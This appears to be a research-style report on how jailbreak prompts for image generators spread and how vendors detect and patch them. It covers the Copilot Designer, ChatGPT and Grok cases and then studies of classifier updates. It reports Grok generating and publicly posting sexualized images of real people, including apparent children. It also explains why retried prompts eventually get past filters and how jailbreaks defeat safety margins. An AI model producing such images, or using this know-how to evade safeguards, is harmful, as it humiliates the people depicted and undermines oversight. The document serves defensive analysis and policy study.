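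The patch left other problems in place. In March 2024 CNBC reported that the same tool, by then called Copilot Designer, drew violent and sexualized scenes in response to ordinary prompts. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had been warning the company about such pictures since December. After CNBC's report Microsoft blocked several of the prompts, but CNBC found that others still produced violent pictures. These prompts were not variants of the Telegram ones, so they don't prove that the January patch failed. The results resemble those in the ChatGPT case two years later, in which users got violence or nudity they hadn't requested.

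The two cases differ in what went viral. In 2024 the pictures reached millions of people, while the techniques circulated mainly in the groups. Most people who saw the pictures on X had no prompt to copy. In 2026 the prompt was the joke, and users posted their pictures to show the results they got with it.

A patch achieves less when the harm comes from pictures that already exist. Microsoft could make it harder to create new pictures of Swift, but it couldn't remove the existing ones from X, and a single picture was enough to harm her. In the ChatGPT case, the people in the pictures didn't exist, so most of the potential harm lay in what users might generate next, and a patch could still prevent much of that.

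Both vendors also acted after journalists contacted them or published stories. OpenAI already had Mindgard's report in May, but according to the BBC, it took more action after the BBC got in touch. Two cases can't establish that publicity causes faster patches, and vendors may quietly fix many bypasses that never reach the news.

### Why image bypasses travel

A picture advertises the prompt that produced it. According to Gangwar, people replied to Kashtanova's post with strange pictures of their own, so each reply also demonstrated the prompt to new readers. That account covers only one thread and doesn't measure how many people tried the prompt because they had seen a picture. The 45 million views in the Swift case were of a post that contained pictures but no instructions. Neither case establishes that image prompts spread faster than text prompts.

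The pictures people post also make a prompt look more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each try a prompt once and it works 5% of the time. Fifty people get a picture worth posting, and the other 950 get a refusal or something dull. Anyone scrolling through the 50 pictures would think the prompt works nearly every time. Most people have no reason to post a refusal, so the failures that Gangwar and Axios reported are a useful correction.

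A prompt that usually fails can still work if people keep retrying it. Mindgard told Axios that trying the prompt again could eventually produce a forbidden picture on Grok. If a prompt works 5% of the time, a person who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The real chance could be lower if the vendor's safeguards consistently reject the same wording or the vendor suspends the account after several attempts.

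Funny pictures may publicize a prompt better than forbidden ones. X eventually suspended the account behind the most-viewed Swift post, and most people wouldn't post a picture of a murdered woman on their own profile. The "restore" joke could spread openly because most of its results were merely odd. Nobody has tested this reasoning on the case, but it suggests that the prompts most likely to go viral are harmless ones that happen to be close to a harmful variant. A vendor that watches only for posts about jailbreaking would miss them.

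Another likely reason for the spread is that copying a prompt takes no skill. Free Press Journal's *5 Times The ChatGPT AI Caricature Viral Trend Went Horribly Wrong* partly credits a simple prompt for the popularity of a different ChatGPT trend, in which people asked for caricatures of themselves, but it doesn't measure the effect. Yu and colleagues' chatbot experiment provides better evidence. If even the self-rated experts there mostly copied prompts, casual users of image generators probably do too. However, Gangwar found that copied prompts don't always work.

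Templates let each user substitute a new subject. The 4chan users, for example, could aim the same technique at one famous woman after another, and a user with no interest in Swift may want a picture of someone else. We can also only infer how much this adds to the spread. Substitution would matter most for non-consensual intimate imagery, because a technique that works on a celebrity may also work on a classmate whose photograph is online.

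Substitution can't explain the "restore" joke, which had no subject to replace. People probably kept trying it because they couldn't predict what they would get, and each new picture gave them something else to post. Although the original prompt named no subject, Garraghan told Axios that someone could adapt Mindgard's altered version to make deepfakes of a real person, but the deepfake that Mindgard showed the BBC came from its other bypass.

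## What happens when one company runs both the image generator and the social network?

In the Taylor Swift case, Microsoft could tighten the filters on its image generator, but only X could take down the posts. A much larger wave of sexual images reached X in late December 2025. This time one company, Elon Musk's xAI, both owned X and made the image generator. Its chatbot, Grok, altered photographs of real people and posted the results on X from its own account.

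### Request, picture and audience in one thread

Any X user can address Grok's public account in a post. Users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the account would post the altered picture in the same thread. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies gave all users these image tools in December 2025, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

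On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge in interest to that day. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many. The timing makes his posts a plausible trigger, but requests to undress people were already rising in December and might have surged without him.

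In 2024, someone who wanted to copy the Telegram group's technique had to find the group, open Microsoft Designer, get past its filter, save the picture and upload it somewhere. On X, a user could read a stranger's request, see the result beneath it and type the same words under a different photograph. Grok took the photograph from the post and published the result from its own account, so the user didn't have to download the photograph or upload the result. As with the "restore" joke, each picture also drew other users' attention to the request that produced it.

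*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Replies made up 95.3% of them, and in 97.5% of those replies the person addressing Grok hadn't written the original post. As few as a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image, so these percentages describe how people used Grok in general. A later AI Forensics policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), wrongly describes all 50,000 as image requests.

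In one thread Bouchaud documents, a teenager posted a picture of herself. Other users asked Grok in the replies for degrading and sexual versions of it, and Grok produced them. Only 6% of the images Bouchaud collected showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

### Counting the pictures

Three groups estimated what share of Grok's public images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, gave the highest estimate, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* details.

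| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | 20,000, with no filter for content | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of the sample |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31 to Jan 8 | 525,000, from Jan 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Dec 29 to Jan 8 | 20,000, chosen at random | People of any sex or age in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

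Chance explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million. With a random sample of 20,000, the 95% margin of error on CCDH's share is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. CCDH's longer period also explains little of the gap, since the roughly 200,000 extra images would add only about 140,000 sexual ones.

Who and what the researchers counted matters far more. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualized images, counting only women would lower its share from 65% to about 53%, halfway to the Times's 41%. The rest of the gap probably comes from CCDH's broad definition, which includes ordinary swimwear, and the Times's deliberately conservative method. Applying the 81% to Bouchaud's figure gives 43%, close to the Times's result.

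All three groups used AI models to label the images. Conger and colleagues checked a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100 images, too few to detect an error of several percentage points. If CCDH's labels overstated the share by five percentage points, its total would be about 230,000 too high, far more than the sampling error.

None of these studies measured consent, so their totals are not counts of victims or of non-consensual images. A picture of an invented woman in a bikini could count, and so could Musk's picture of himself, at least under CCDH's definition. The totals also leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, and Bouchaud's sample excludes posts that disappeared before he collected it on January 2.

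The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of apparent children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud identified 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, drawn from a slightly earlier period. He checked by hand only the images that Google's Gemini had labeled as showing someone 18 or younger, so he would have missed any young people Gemini mistakenly labeled as older.

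*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents CCDH's estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the estimate because 23,000 is a central figure, not a minimum, and an image that met CCDH's definition might not meet a legal one. Still, CCDH's sample contained 101 such images, which is far too many to dismiss as a few odd cases.

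Some counts over shorter periods seem to contradict these totals. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 as the total for the whole day. Bloomberg is probably right, because its hourly rate implies about 161,000 images a day, reasonably close to the Times's average of 200,000. Indicator's figure is about a thirtieth of that average.

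Indicator also cites the AI detection company Copyleaks, which estimated roughly one image a minute and called that conservative. Firstpost reports that the digital forensics firm Peryton Intelligence found a peak of nearly 200,000 image requests on January 2. That is less than half the Times's daily average of 490,000 images of all kinds, so Peryton may have counted only some types of request.

### What X restricted, and what still worked

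X limited Grok's account in two steps. The sources differ by a day on both, perhaps because of time zones.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction on X | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9 | Only paying users could generate or edit images with Grok | Paying users could continue, and Grok's app and website still made sexual images |
| January 14 or 15 | Nobody could ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing | Grok's account still drew women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and the app and website still made sexual images |

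The paywall substantially reduced the number of images Grok generated. AI Forensics found that verified users had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. If those users kept requesting images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. AI Forensics objects that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Payment records make users easier to identify, but that helps only if somebody follows up.

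A second measure changed what Grok generated. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. The paywall alone would probably not have caused that drop unless paying users requested very different images from everyone else, so X or xAI had probably begun filtering by then. X announced the broader ban at about the same time.

The restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website. On January 7, Wired and AI Forensics had reported that people were using the website to make fully explicit pornography. AI Forensics found that Grok could still generate sexualized images of individuals on January 20, and Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the app and website still allowed sexual content in private. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The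 News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

X could have acted sooner. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualized images of two young girls. X introduced the paywall 11 days after that apology and the ban on revealing clothing about 17 days after it. At the Times's average rate, each extra day during the surge meant about 200,000 more sexualized images of women.

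On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available through direct links even after X removed the posts.

### Bypass or permitted output?

Most of these pictures probably didn't require a jailbreak. AI Forensics found that people got them with simple requests and concluded that the system "worked as intended". Virginia's attorney general argues in the state's lawsuit that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and Musk had shared bikini pictures himself.

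The company describes the same events as misuse. SpaceX now owns the businesses, and its AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI, said in November that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool. X also said in January that it would "continue to have zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, which implies that its rules had already forbidden such images.

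Both descriptions can be partly true, depending on the picture. Bikini pictures of adults appear to have been permitted until mid-January, when X announced that it would no longer allow them. Sexual images of children were never permitted, yet Grok made them in response to plain requests, so safeguards against them were either missing or ineffective. Grok generated an apology that cited a failure in safeguards, but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of what its makers built or intended.

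Nobody outside the company has published a list of the filters Grok had in December, so the share of prompts that bypassed one is unknown. Bypasses became easier to tell apart from permitted requests after January 14, because anyone who reworded a request to get a bikini picture past the new block was using a jailbreak prompt. But a picture of someone in a one-piece bathing suit may have been either a bypass or something X had chosen not to block.

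### Are users responsible?

On January 3 Musk wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's Safety account took the same position, and that X referred the BBC to that statement when Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. According to AI Forensics, xAI's terms also make users responsible for what Grok generates. SpaceXSI said in November that it acts against accounts, notifies law enforcement and wants offenders prosecuted.

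Users do bear responsibility, because they chose the person in the photograph and asked for the change. UK law already made it an offense to share an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, and since February 6 it has also been unlawful to create or request one (Ofcom, 2026).

But Musk's comparison with uploading is weak. An uploader brings a finished picture to a platform, whereas here the company's model made the picture and the company's account posted it. Punishing users would also have been a slow way to stop the surge. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, and most of the 4.4 million images had not yet been made. A filter could block such requests from all of those users at once, without anyone identifying them.

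### Regulators and courts

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened its investigation a week later. The case was still open on October 14, when Ofcom last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom is now focusing on whether X met its duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act. It has made no finding on the duties to protect children from pornography, because X fixed a flaw in its age checks that Ofcom considers not directly related to the reports about Grok. As of the October update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, and X would have the right to respond to one before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

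Ofcom can investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created them, because the law generally doesn't cover what a chatbot makes for one user in private. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI on February 3.

The European Commission ordered X to preserve its Grok records on January 8 and opened a formal investigation on January 26. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the required risk report before adding it (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). DW reported that X responded by pointing to its January 14 restrictions. Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome on December 3. The Commission has fined X €120 million, but that was for breaking transparency rules.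 The US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on January 14. Two days later he demanded that the company immediately stop the creation and distribution of these images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* ends with that letter and lists the case as under investigation.

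A class action filed on January 23 alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Oregon accuses the operators of promoting X and Grok as safe, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). Because the states' claims focus on what the companies built and advertised, the defense that users wrote the requests may be weaker.

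Malaysia and Indonesia acted much faster, blocking Grok on January 12. Ofcom would need a court order to have X blocked in Britain, and the law sets strict conditions for one. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggests a new power to make companies take interim action in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). A quick block also cuts off people who use the service harmlessly.

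X introduced its main restrictions in January, before Ofcom or the Commission had decided anything. Press coverage, national blocks and new investigations all came within the same two weeks, so it is hard to tell which of them led the company to act.

### Does joint control create a stronger duty?

AI Forensics argues that a company that owns both the model and the platform can coordinate them. X was unusually well placed to notice the problem. Both the requests and the pictures appeared on its own service, so it didn't need a researcher to report them. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history. He didn't mention the images, but X was clearly watching its traffic.

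Outsiders saw less than the company did. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that until the investigation "we did not know" what Grok had done, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the platform. A company that blocks outside research has more reason to do that research itself.

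X also knew who had posted the original photograph, which gave it a clue about consent that a separate vendor would usually lack. It could have blocked revealing edits of other people's photographs while still letting users edit their own. This rule would sometimes fail, because people post pictures of their friends. A determined user could also get around it by reposting the victim's photograph, but that would have put back one of the steps that Grok had removed.

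The company also controlled more of the remedy, because it could decide who was allowed to ask Grok for images, what Grok would draw and which posts stayed up. But it couldn't recall copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere. Marsh notes that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok.

Even when one company owns both services, the law may not hold them jointly responsible. AI Forensics reads the Digital Services Act as not covering Grok's own website and apps. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed Grok's risks. None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

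The stronger duty comes from being able to both see the requests and switch the account off, whoever owns the model. If X had rented another company's model to run the same public account, it could still have done both. Grok's private app has no public feed to spread the request, so the argument adds little there to the duty that any vendor has.

A company that has the controls may not use them. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate said Grok had 83.5 million monthly users late that year. Shared ownership also removes a possible check. An independent X might have cut off a vendor's chatbot that was harassing its users, and an independent vendor might have withdrawn its model from a platform that was damaging its reputation. In January 2026 one owner controlled both decisions, and he had helped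 popularize the pictures.

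## How do vendors find and patch a circulating bypass, and why do patches fail?

X could see both the requests to Grok and the resulting pictures on its own network. Most vendors see only what reaches their model, so they rely on their own records and on outsiders to learn that a bypass is circulating. They then have to reproduce it, choose, test and release a fix, and watch for the bypass to return. Nearly all the published evidence on this work comes from chatbots. Most of it concerns classifiers, because a vendor can retrain a small classifier much faster than the model it protects.

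### Noticing the bypass

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company looks for jailbreaks that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic pays outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreak prompts and leaked account keys. It also pays $1,500 to $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks. If a good one takes a skilled person 50 hours to find, the top bounty works out to $520 an hour.

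Anthropic also searches its own traffic for jailbreaks. A classifier that checks requests as they arrive has to be fast and use little compute, but a vendor can run a larger, slower one over conversations afterward. This won't stop the first person who uses a jailbreak, but it can reveal prompts that nobody has posted publicly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the vendor must keep users' conversations to do this, which many users may not want.

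Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a filter that screens the requests sent to its customers' chatbots and the chatbots' answers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the company keeps the filter up to date. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, research papers, security forums and their own attack exercises. To find new kinds of forbidden content, software also measures how far each conversation is in meaning, on average, from the ten most similar examples in the filter's training data. It keeps the most distant conversations and groups them by similarity. Staff review a group once it has at least 30 members. This threshold saves them from investigating every odd request, but a new kind of misuse can occur 29 times before anyone looks at it.

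Searching for unusual requests also misses forbidden requests that look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a filter that updates itself when it receives a prompt unlike earlier ones. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation, it never triggered, because the requests read like normal text. They were comparing it with their own system, but the result is easy to believe. A request to restore a photograph, like the one in the ChatGPT joke, would probably look ordinary too.

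*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty program. It also buys them on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. The seller can still sell the same prompt to somebody else, but the developer can start work on a patch.

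### Reproducing it

A vendor that tries a reported prompt a few times may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and the vendor would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For the same reason, a few refusals after a patch are weak evidence that the patch worked.

The vendor also needs to know how many types of harmful answer the prompt can produce. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates this test. The software starts with a conversation in which a chatbot gave a harmful answer, and uses a language model to separate the jailbreak wording from the harmful question. It then attaches the wording to ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and labels the prompt a jailbreak if the chatbot's harmful answers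 cover at least five types. This method, which the researchers call active monitoring, caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

Active monitoring is designed to ignore narrow jailbreaks, so it would miss a prompt that only produces sexual pictures of real people. An image vendor could instead test the prompt on photographs of different people, keeping the type of harm fixed, to find out whether it works on anyone.

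### Choosing a fix

The simplest fix is to block a phrase. According to the Frontier Model Forum, pattern matching is fast and consistent but can miss anything that depends on context. Retraining a classifier takes longer and usually covers more rewordings. Retraining the model itself is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training in released chatbots is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining can also make a model too cautious. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that starts declining legitimate medical questions after repeated patches.

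The vendor can restrict a feature instead of changing its filters, as X did when it stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. It can also ban the accounts that used the prompt, but other people can still copy it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer checks users' identities so that a banned person can't easily return under another name.

The classifier times in this table come from Sangfor and Anthropic, while the other speeds are rough estimates.

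| Fix | Speed | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase | Minutes to hours | The same wording and close copies | Blocks harmless uses of the phrase |
| Retrain a classifier | One to ten days | Many variants, if the training examples resemble them | Usually blocks more harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new version | Can make the model refuse too much |
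| Restrict a feature | Hours to days | Any wording that depends on the feature | Harmless users lose the feature |
| Ban accounts | Minutes, once identified | Only those accounts | Can punish people who found the bypass by accident |

A vendor can combine these, for example by blocking a phrase on the first day, even though this annoys some users, and removing the block when a better classifier is ready. Anthropic says its choice depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much it unlocks, what the fix would cost and how it would affect legitimate users.

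Image vendors must also choose whether to patch the check on the prompt or the check on the finished picture. Because the picture check doesn't depend on wording, improving it could stop variants the vendor has never seen, including those in other languages, though it still couldn't detect a lack of consent.

### Testing the fix against variants

A patch that blocks only the reported prompt will fail as soon as somebody rewords the prompt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a vendor could get from a single example. The study used six known types of attack on chatbots, plus a modified version of each to imitate attackers who adapt. The researchers gave five kinds of defense one successful example of each original type, then measured how often new attacks succeeded.

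The best defense, a retrained classifier, reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the original types and by 93.6% for the modified versions, while blocking only slightly more harmless requests. Text patterns written by an AI model cut the success rate of the original types more than 15-fold. They did considerably worse on the modified versions, which is the main argument against relying on blocked phrases.

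The classifier did so well because the researchers trained it on up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, which a language model wrote to target other harmful requests. When they trained it on copies of the original example instead, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

These results are two years old and came from GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. The researchers chose their modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can see which attempts fail and keep adjusting. Peng and colleagues add that rapid patching may not be enough where a single output can do substantial harm. That applies to sexual pictures of real people, so an image vendor can't rely on fast patching instead of blocking such pictures in the first place.

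Later systems apply the idea routinely. In the *AdaptiveGuard* paper's own tests, the filter needed a median of two update rounds to reach its best performance against a new attack. It learned fixed templates easily, but the most complex attacks took up to 38 rounds.

Ming and colleagues report results from a filter in commercial use. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and collecting at least 30 examples. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and other software checks them before the filter is retrained. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. These times are measured from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude any time the bypass had already been circulating. Between April and June 2026, the process dealt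 with 14 of 15 new threats.

The filter must also pass a test before release. Ming and colleagues use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a filter misses attacks or blocks harmless requests. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. They also tested the final version on attacks recreated from three published papers and not used in training. It scored between 92 and 97, so it had learned more than the wording of its training examples. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which has an interest in good results, but the team has published its test sets.

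*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that avoids retraining. The filter compares each prompt with a stored collection of known jailbreaks and with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. It also searches for new public datasets of jailbreaks, favoring popular ones. If a prompt gets past this comparison but the filter then catches the harmful answer, the filter adds the prompt to its collection. When the filter started with an empty collection, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after an average of 90 attacks.

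Ming and colleagues object that a system that stores old attacks can recognize an attack only after encountering it, and copes poorly with variants. The strategy summaries are meant to solve this problem and may partly succeed. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, Chang and colleagues' filter detected 87.5%, compared with 54.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. But they tested the filter in front of old chatbots with weak safeguards, such as GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence of how much protection it would add to a current model.

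### Testing the fix on harmless requests

Even a tiny rate of false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, affects many people. Suppose a vendor receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else:

- Attacks stopped: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999

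Ten attacks get through, and only 9% of the blocked requests are attacks. If the vendor suspended an account for every blocked request, about ten in eleven suspensions would be mistakes.

Now suppose the vendor loosens the filter so that it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of other requests. The filter then misses another 40 attacks but blocks about 5,000 fewer harmless requests. The stricter filter therefore blocks about 125 more harmless requests for each extra attack it stops. That ratio would be easy to defend for a filter against sexual pictures of children, but absurd for one against mild profanity.

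The share of blocked requests that are attacks also rises when a prompt goes viral. With 10,000 attacks a day instead of 1,000, the stricter filter stops 9,900 attacks and blocks 9,990 harmless requests, so about half of the requests it blocks are attacks. A vendor could reasonably use a strict filter while a bypass is spreading and relax it later.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports how often Anthropic's classifiers refused real traffic. The company's first published classifiers of this kind refused 0.38% of requests, while the new system refused 0.05% in a month-long trial on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 10 million requests a day, that is 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. But much of the improvement came before the redesign, since a later version of the old system refused only 0.073%. These figures include genuine attacks as well as false positives,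 and they cover only weapons-related topics, which few people ask about. An image filter would probably make more mistakes, because it has to judge faces and bodies, which appear in a large share of harmless requests.

A patch can reduce false positives. When Sangfor retrained its filter on one role-play technique, the share of harmless role-play requests it wrongly flagged in a test set fell from 67% to 1.7%. The filter had learned to treat role-play itself as a sign of an attack, and the harmless half of the new training data corrected this. Ming and colleagues make some of these examples deliberately difficult. For instance, they pair requests for help with gambling with requests for material that discourages it, so the filter can't tell them apart by topic alone.

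### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic has its cybersecurity classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, called the "safety margin." Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and Anthropic really wants to stop only those above 50. With a margin of 20 points, the classifier blocks everything above 30 instead of everything above 50.

Somebody finds a jailbreak prompt that makes any request look 15 points safer. A dangerous request that should score 60 now scores 45. It would get through without the margin, but the margin stops it. A probably harmless request that should score 40 now scores 25 and gets through. The jailbreak works, but it only unlocks a request that Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway. A stronger jailbreak that lowered scores by 35 points would get the dangerous request through too.

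The margin hurts people whose honest requests score between 30 and 50. Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of requests for activities in this band, such as scanning publicly accessible computer systems. The company can adjust the size of the margin and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. It passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer.

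Image generators that draw a milder picture instead of refusing already do something similar. But a wide margin around nudity would also catch medical illustrations and many historical artworks. The case for a margin is stronger when a request includes a photograph of a real person, because being too strict inconveniences the user, while being too lenient can humiliate someone who never used the product.

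### Releasing the patch

Anthropic reports that it can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but it expects to need weeks or months to develop a new defense when an attack reveals a fundamental weakness. Clymer and colleagues assume that their imaginary developer updates its models and classifiers every 24 hours. Sangfor's times suggest that daily updates are realistic for a small classifier but not for a large model.

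Cunningham and colleagues' system is an example of the slow kind of fix. Anthropic's earlier design had separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless when read separately. The new design reads the answer together with the request. At first this made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run. The team then added a very cheap check that screens all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, which cut the cost to 3.5% of the old system's.

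People Anthropic invited to attack the old system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version. The final version's rate is much lower, but with so few weaknesses found, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 15% of the time even if both systems were equally easy to break. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version during these tests. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, calls this a first for Anthropic's method, but notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a more powerful way to attack closed models the following month.

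The trial on real traffic lasted from December 1 to January 1. In such a trial, the new classifier records its decisions without blocking anything, so the vendor can count false positives without inconveniencing users. A vendor with a viral bypass can't wait a month, but with 10 million requests a day it could estimate the overall refusal rate within an hour. It might still miss problems that affect only a small group of users, such as nurses or art students.

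### How quickly a filter goes out of date

A vendor that releases a patch and doesn't keep updating it will gradually miss more attacks, even if the patch worked at first. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from a set Shen and colleagues had collected on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere. Piet and colleagues kept only prompts that could be combined with any harmful question, which ruled out about two thirds of the 2,674 they examined. Many of the rejected prompts were long role-play scenarios designed to produce explicit text.

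The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate what people might have used each day. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded jailbreak prompts and voted them up or down. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they measured popularity by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and estimated the values in between. This gave them 76 distinct prompts, from which they drew ten a day, with repeats.

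Each draw followed one of two rules, with a 50% chance of either. The first represents novices, who use whatever is well known, so a prompt's chance of selection is proportional to its net votes. The other represents experienced users, who follow trends, so the chance is proportional to how fast the net votes are growing. In both cases the probability of drawing prompt *i* is

*pᵢ* = *wᵢ* / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₘ*),

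where *m* is the number of prompts on the site that day. The weight *wᵢ* is the prompt's net votes under the novice rule and its daily growth in net votes under the other. Negative values count as zero.

Suppose the site lists three prompts. Prompt A has 600 net votes and is losing 5 a day, B has 300 and is gaining 20, and C has 100 and is gaining 60.

| Prompt | Net votes | Daily change | Novice rule | Experienced rule | Overall chance |
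|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | −5 | 600/1,000 = 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 300 | +20 | 300/1,000 = 30% | 20/80 = 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 100 | +60 | 100/1,000 = 10% | 60/80 = 75% | 42.5% |

C has the fewest votes but is the most likely to be drawn. A vendor that ranked prompts by total votes would look at it last.

Votes are an imperfect measure, since they reflect the opinions of logged-in users on one website. The simulation also introduces each prompt on the day its votes peaked, so it omits the early period when a vendor would most like to find it. Because 76 prompts fill 3,000 places, each appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful question attached each time. This repetition makes detection easier than it would be if every attacker wrote a new prompt.

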